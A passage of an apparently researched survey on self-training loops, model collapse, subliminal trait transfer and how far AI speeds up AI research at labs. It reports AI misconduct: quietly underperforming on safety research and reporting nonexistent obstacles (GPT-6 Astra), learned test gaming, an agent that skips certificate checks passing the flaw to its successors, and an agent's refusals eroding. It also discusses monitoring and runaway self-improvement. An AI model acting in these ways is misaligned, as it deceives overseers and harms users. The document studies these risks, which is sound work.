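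Lin then tested remedies over ten consecutive stages of up to 20 steps each. Early stopping carried the best version of the model into the next stage and ended that stage three steps after the point at which the previous one had peaked. Another remedy kept a record of earlier stages and used it to decide whether to continue, shorten a stage or go back. A third replaced REINFORCE with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the final scores were:

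| Training | Final score | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | |
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with a record of earlier stages | 13.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each recovered most of the loss, but nothing worked better than leaving the model as it was. Under GRPO, the score still dropped by about 17 points from peak to end within a stage, much as it did under REINFORCE, but less of that drop carried over to the next stage. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs, but the other collapsed to zero in its last stage.

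The exact numbers may be unreliable, since Lin describes using only 50 training problems and 30 test problems per stage. When Lin retested models after five stages, those trained with plain REINFORCE scored 41.5% on Python problems of similar difficulty, compared with 12.3% in the main results. The rise and fall within a run is well supported, but the claim that training left the models worse than before is less certain.

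A solver can train for a long time against a sound grader without collapsing. Bailey and colleagues also used a form of REINFORCE, and their solver was still improving after 200 rounds. They had thousands of theorems, skipped those the solver proved more than half the time, and kept supplying new ones. When they switched to CISPO, a close relative of GRPO, the solver's outputs quickly lost their variety. It then proved a given theorem either always or never, so the proposer's difficulty score was almost always zero and self-play added nothing. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a bonus for variety, or a penalty for moving away from the original model, could make such algorithms usable. Lin's experience with penalties suggests this may take some care.

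### Is the filter or the reward decisive?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a loop's survival depends mainly on the filter, and that the reward is secondary. Chen and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They tried a filter in which the model answered each question three times with the source document and three times without it, and they kept the question only if the two majority answers matched. This filter raised the benchmark average by less than one point and nearly doubled the computation required, while changing the source of the proposer's reward raised the average by more than eight points.

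The two filters used different information. Pu and colleagues ran the program, so the result didn't depend on what the model had learned. Chen and colleagues used six answers from the model being trained, which can all contain the same mistake. Their kind of filter removes questions the model answers inconsistently but keeps those it consistently gets wrong, which are the dangerous ones in a loop. CrossFit worked better because its scores came from a solver that hadn't learned the mistake. Both successful remedies added information that the loop's errors hadn't affected, and whether it came through the filter or the reward seems to matter less.

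What a filter checks also matters. Lean ensured that the solver trained only on valid proofs, but the new theorems still became convoluted. With a perfect filter, the Python loop was stable but stopped learning. Checking for soundness keeps a model from learning falsehoods, but the model also needs relevant and varied tasks to keep learning. The best evidence on how to improve relevance and variety comes from changes to the proposer's reward.

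Pu and colleagues' filtered runs with an agreement reward stayed stable, which is surprising because the sharpening argument predicts an eventual decline even on sound problems. A steady supply of new programs may have protected the runs. But they lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable combination stayed stable for longer than that, so the decline may not have started yet.

### Small models, narrow tasks

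All the models in training had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and every experiment relied on something from outside the loop:

| Study | Task | Longest run | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Proofs in Lean | 200 rounds | Target theorems and a hand-tuned Guide |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics questions | 5 rounds | A coding model to compare questions |
| Pu and colleagues | Predicting a program's output | 700 steps | The Python interpreter |
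| Chen and colleagues | Questions answered by searching | 3 rounds | Source documents |
| Wei and colleagues | Mathematics questions | 7 rounds | A model to diagnose errors and 600 labelled questions |
| Lin | Programming problems | 200 steps | The problems and their tests |

"Many rounds" therefore means very different amounts of training in different experiments, and only the theorem experiment ran long enough to give much evidence of where self-play levels off. It also had the most reliable grader and the easiest job for the proposer, which only had to write a statement because Lean checked the proofs. Bailey and colleagues point out that in most other fields the proposer would also have to build an environment and a grader.

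None of the studies trained agents on long tasks. Most used single written answers, and Chen and colleagues' search agents took at most five actions per question. Generated environments for longer work are probably less reliable than a short Python program. Chae and colleagues had a coding agent rebuild websites, and the grader was wrong in about a quarter of the audited cases. Grader errors differ from filter leaks, but Pu and colleagues' loop broke down at a leak rate somewhere between 20% and 40%, so errors on that scale could be dangerous in a loop that keeps training on its own tasks.

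Larger models might avoid some of these failures, since they make fewer factual mistakes and write fewer broken tasks. They might also be better at finding tasks that earn the proposer a reward without teaching the solver anything, as Self-play SWE-RL warned. The CrossFit results offer weak evidence about scale. Without CrossFit, the 9-billion-parameter model ended with more false agreement than the 4-billion-parameter one, although it answered more questions correctly.

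## Finished work as training data for the next model (to December 2026)

Developers collect the successful attempts, repaired code and generated websites from training runs and train later models on them, as *KLong* did with Claude's attempts. They usually apply a filter like STaR's, which keeps only the attempts that passed. The later model may lose some of the earlier model's abilities, because a limited sample of work can't include examples of them all. It may also pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on.

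### Copies of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) measured the loss in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28. Given a prompt about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

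Training each model on samples of the previous model's output can cause model collapse. Rare material disappears first, because a sample often misses it and the next model can't learn what its data doesn't contain. In later generations, the outputs become more and more alike.

Suppose the real data are the weights of a bakery's loaves, which have a standard deviation of 10 grams. If someone estimates the average from 100 loaves, the estimate will typically be off by about 1 gram. The next person averages 100 invented weights, scattered around that estimate with the same standard deviation, instead of weighing real loaves. If this continues, each round adds a new error of the same size, so the expected squared error after k rounds is k square grams. After 100 rounds the typical error is 10 grams, the same as from weighing a single loaf.

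Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. If each round adds its invented weights to the existing pile, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the pile, and its error moves the average by only 1/k as much. The expected squared error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table also includes a compromise in which the pile stays at 100 weights but 10 of them come from newly weighed loaves each round:

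| Round | Replace all the data | 10% new real data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data. They also trained small language models on children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones made the models worse each round, while adding generated stories to the real ones kept performance steady.

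Keeping the old data puts a limit on the damage, but the dataset grows every round, and so does the computing needed to train on all of it. The invented loaf weights also never improve the estimate. After 100 rounds it is still worse than the estimate from the first 100 loaves, because nobody has weighed any more loaves since.

### What checking adds

Running a test suite adds information that the model's own output lacks, because the result depends on what the code does. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of checking model output before training on it, using two tasks: calculating a property of matrices and summarizing news articles. Training on unchecked output caused collapse in both. Selecting the output with a checker could prevent it, even when the checker made mistakes.

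However, a checker can pass only what the model writes. Suppose 90% of a model's correct patches for some kind of bug use a common method and 10% use an unusual one. If 20 correct patches go into the next model's training data, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of them uses the unusual method. All 20 would pass the tests, but the next model might never learn the unusual method.

A biased test reduces variety more than chance does. One SWE-bench test accepted only repairs that used a particular function name. If a test always accepts the common method but rejects the unusual one half the time, and each model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the odds in favour of the common method double every generation. Starting at 9:1, they reach 288:1 after five generations. Checking therefore protects correctness, but variety depends more on keeping old data and sampling widely.

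Research from 2026 mostly supports the view that the checker is important. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improvement loops use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Systems with stronger signals had improved themselves more. The survey covered only published work, which probably leaves out companies' most advanced loops.

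Accumulating finished work can also make agents worse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. In another, as an agent stored more skills, it got worse at retrieving the right one and at its tasks. The bound on model collapse doesn't cover this retrieval problem, because it assumes that a model learns from all its data and doesn't have to search it.

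### Traits passed on through numbers

Checks for correctness also miss traits that have no visible connection to the task. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed every response that wasn't a plain list of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining responses and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 ways. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

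Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed to students in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher model to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and collected number lists from it. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning about mathematics problems.

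The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, though it did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial weights. Showing a model the number lists in its prompt, without training it on them, did not produce the effect.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limit. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and then the teacher's weights change by a small amount δ. Write J for the matrix that says how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. When the student takes a small step to make its outputs match the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

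δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

which can't be negative, whatever the inputs are. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights as a whole, or at least never away from them. If the student started with different weights, δ has no particular meaning for it. The proof covers one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many, so it explains the experiments but doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

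*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in open models and traced it to a small number of tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect. Rewording the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

This makes the numbers experiment a poor guide to how strongly traits will pass through varied real data. But the condition it depends on, shared starting weights, is common. Companies often train several versions of a model from one base, and the usual self-training loop fine-tunes a model on attempts by an earlier version of itself. Training a successor from new starting weights should block this route, but the successor could still learn habits that the attempts openly display.

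### Honest attempts that teach cheating

Earlier experiments showed that a few gamed attempts in the training data can teach a model to hack, so the obvious remedy is to remove them. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested what happens when that removal is perfect. Their method had three steps:

1. Give a model coding problems, with a system prompt that encourages it to game the tests, and have it reason before answering.
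2. Discard every attempt that games the tests.
3. Fine-tune the model on the honest attempts, with the encouragement deleted from the prompt.

After training, the model gamed the tests more often, even on problems of the same kind as those it had trained on. The attempts it trained on had honest outcomes, but their reasoning discussed gaming the tests more than the model's reasoning normally did. Azarbal and colleagues concluded that training had reinforced this kind of reasoning.

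Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the encouraging prompt makes the model consider a shortcut in 80 of 100 attempts, and it takes the shortcut in half of those. The filter removes those 40 attempts and keeps the other 60. In 40 of these 60, or 67%, the model considered the shortcut and decided against it. If it normally considers shortcuts in only 10% of attempts, training on this set will make it consider them far more often. Training will also strengthen the decision not to take the shortcut, so cheating could increase or decrease; in the experiment, it increased.

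The change of prompt matters because the model wrote the attempts under one instruction and learned from them under another. Azarbal and colleagues later used such a change to reduce gaming in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They generated attempts with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour and trained the models on them with one that permitted it. The permissive prompt resembles the one that reduced misalignment in Anthropic's reward-hacking study.

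A developer who reuses an earlier model's work should therefore keep the original prompts and look at the reasoning as well as the result. This isn't possible if the work was saved with only the label "passed".

### Agents that lose safety training

Successors can also lose desirable behaviors. Pu, Gao and colleagues cite work by Qi and others showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Loops that train on mathematics or code include nothing that would maintain those refusals.

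*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shuai Shao and colleagues, looked for this in agents that improve themselves. The researchers tested models trained by self-play, including models from Absolute Zero, and found that safety scores generally fell. They also tested agents that keep their weights fixed but save their past work and consult it on later tasks. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it built up a memory of past work and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

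A stored record of successful tasks gives an agent many examples of doing what it was asked and few of declining, which may explain the change. Deleting the record would presumably undo the change, but it would be harder to reverse in a successor fine-tuned on the same record.

Pu, Gao and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Roesner and Kohno followed a security flaw from one version of an agent to the next. In the system they used, called Hyperagents, one agent rewrites a second agent, which does the tasks, and also rewrites its own method for making improvements. Some of the benchmark's tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which an ordinary connection rejects. The first agent solved the problem by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further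 rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

The clean benchmark didn't remove the flaw because skipping a security check never makes an ordinary task fail. The same problem would arise with a generated environment that lets agents ignore a safety rule. Replacing that environment with better ones won't teach the successor to follow the rule unless the new ones penalize breaking it.

### How much of the research models do

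At AI companies, models do part of the work of building their successors, but people still direct it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a figure on this in late 2026, but the two figures measure different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a success rate. The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied greatly with the kind of work:

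| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The figure for environments comes from a Russian article on OpenAI's data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This figure is the most relevant here because a closed loop would need agents to build sound environments for their successors. Small models can write short Python puzzles for one another, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's real work on environments.

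The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that staff give to agents, not all of OpenAI's research. If those tasks made up a fifth of the research, agents would be completing about 9% of the total. Staff may also choose different tasks as the agents improve, so the figures for March and October may cover different kinds of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. Researchers told OpenAI that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

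Anthropic instead estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes publishing this figure regularly, along with data on computing and the oversight of agents. The estimate uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody is involved. Anthropic used internal documents and Slack messages to place its work on the scale. In August, 26% of the work had reached level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached level 5.

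Part of the large jump from below 1% to 26% in six months may be due to where the scale sets its thresholds, because work that moves from slightly below level 4 to slightly above it counts as a complete change. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate work that AI produced.

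Anthropic's figures imply that people review only about one in every one to two million of its agents' transcripts. An automated monitor checks each action before an agent takes it, and a second system reviews the transcripts later. The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, and sends about 50 to human reviewers. If a successor model trains on such transcripts, almost everything it learns from will have passed only automated checks.

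### Quiet underperformance on safety research

Models now do some of the research on keeping models safe. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra often did this work badly without saying so. For example, it abandoned solutions that worked or reported obstacles that didn't exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the company's November study of this behavior. Researchers made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

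Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 points after OpenAI removed them. It shrank to 0.75 points only when the company also removed every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to hold back safety research or hide its abilities. The simplest explanation is that the model is too cautious about work that often involves deliberately misbehaving models, and fails to refuse openly.

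The gap was almost zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew during training. In certain tests, one grader in that training tended to score quietly reduced help above both open refusal and full help, though OpenAI couldn't show that this grader caused the behaviour. Such a trait could pass down the wider loop if a model like Astra built the safety tests for its successor and left them incomplete. The successor would then face weaker checks, and its own attempts could become training data for the model after it.

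Zvi Mowshowitz collects researchers' reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the finding a sign that developers don't understand what is happening inside their models and should back off from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. That conclusion doesn't depend on the model having had a bad motive, because a cautious model that leaves out part of a safety test produces the same incomplete test as a hostile one. It is somewhat reassuring that the measured effect was modest and that researchers noticed it by using the model, but they would have fewer chances to notice if agents did the work without them.

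### Would improvement run away?

A closed loop is worrying because each model might build the next one faster. Suppose each generation takes *a* times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas are gone, and each new model makes research *b* times as fast. The time between generations then changes by a factor of *a*/*b*. If the first interval is 12 months and the factor is one-half, the next intervals are 6 months, 3 months and so on, and in theory infinitely many generations fit into two years. If research becomes twice as fast but each generation needs three times as much of it, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

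METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The main evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a combined score on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace.

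These numbers are best treated as rough, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons that METR itself gives. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

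Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger speed-up in informal polls, saying its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR explained in July why the company as a whole could speed up far less. If coding is half the work and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double output. With coding 12 times as fast, output would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85.

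People who expect runaway improvement answer that AI is starting to do the other half too. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that a company could run thousands or millions of copies of a model that does research as well as a top scientist, whereas perhaps only a few dozen people now drive the biggest advances. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simply extending the trend puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

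But a faster pace over one year doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Chen and colleagues' survey adds that limited computing, the tendency of closed loops to collapse and the need for outside evidence still constrain self-improvement. Computing is probably the most important constraint for a large company. More copies of a model can propose more experiments, but each large experiment still needs processors and time. Collapse is less of an obstacle, since companies can keep their old data and gather new results from experiments and users.

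The evidence is therefore fairly strong that AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic, but weak on whether this speedup will lead to further speedups. The acceleration already matters for safety because Anthropic had planned for it, setting an early warning threshold of two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

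### A wait before the next step

In a November 30, 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from accelerating. Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

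The arithmetic supports the comparison with control rods. In the accelerating example, the intervals shrink towards zero, but with a 90-day wait, a new model's extra speed can feed into the next one at most about four times a year, however fast the research becomes. Older models could keep working during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop. The rule would also have to cover the new model's transcripts, or a developer could train a successor on its finished work before the wait was over.

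Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the plan trusts the regulator too much and would let the leading companies shape rules that keep others out. Congressman Greg Casar, another critic, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He described even Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model as very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants a law because a company or country that waited alone would lose much of its lead, but a US law would not bind China.

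The value of a wait depends on what testers can find during it. OpenAI first noticed Astra's underperformance on August 20. When it published its study 76 days later, about the length of the proposed wait, it still hadn't found the cause.
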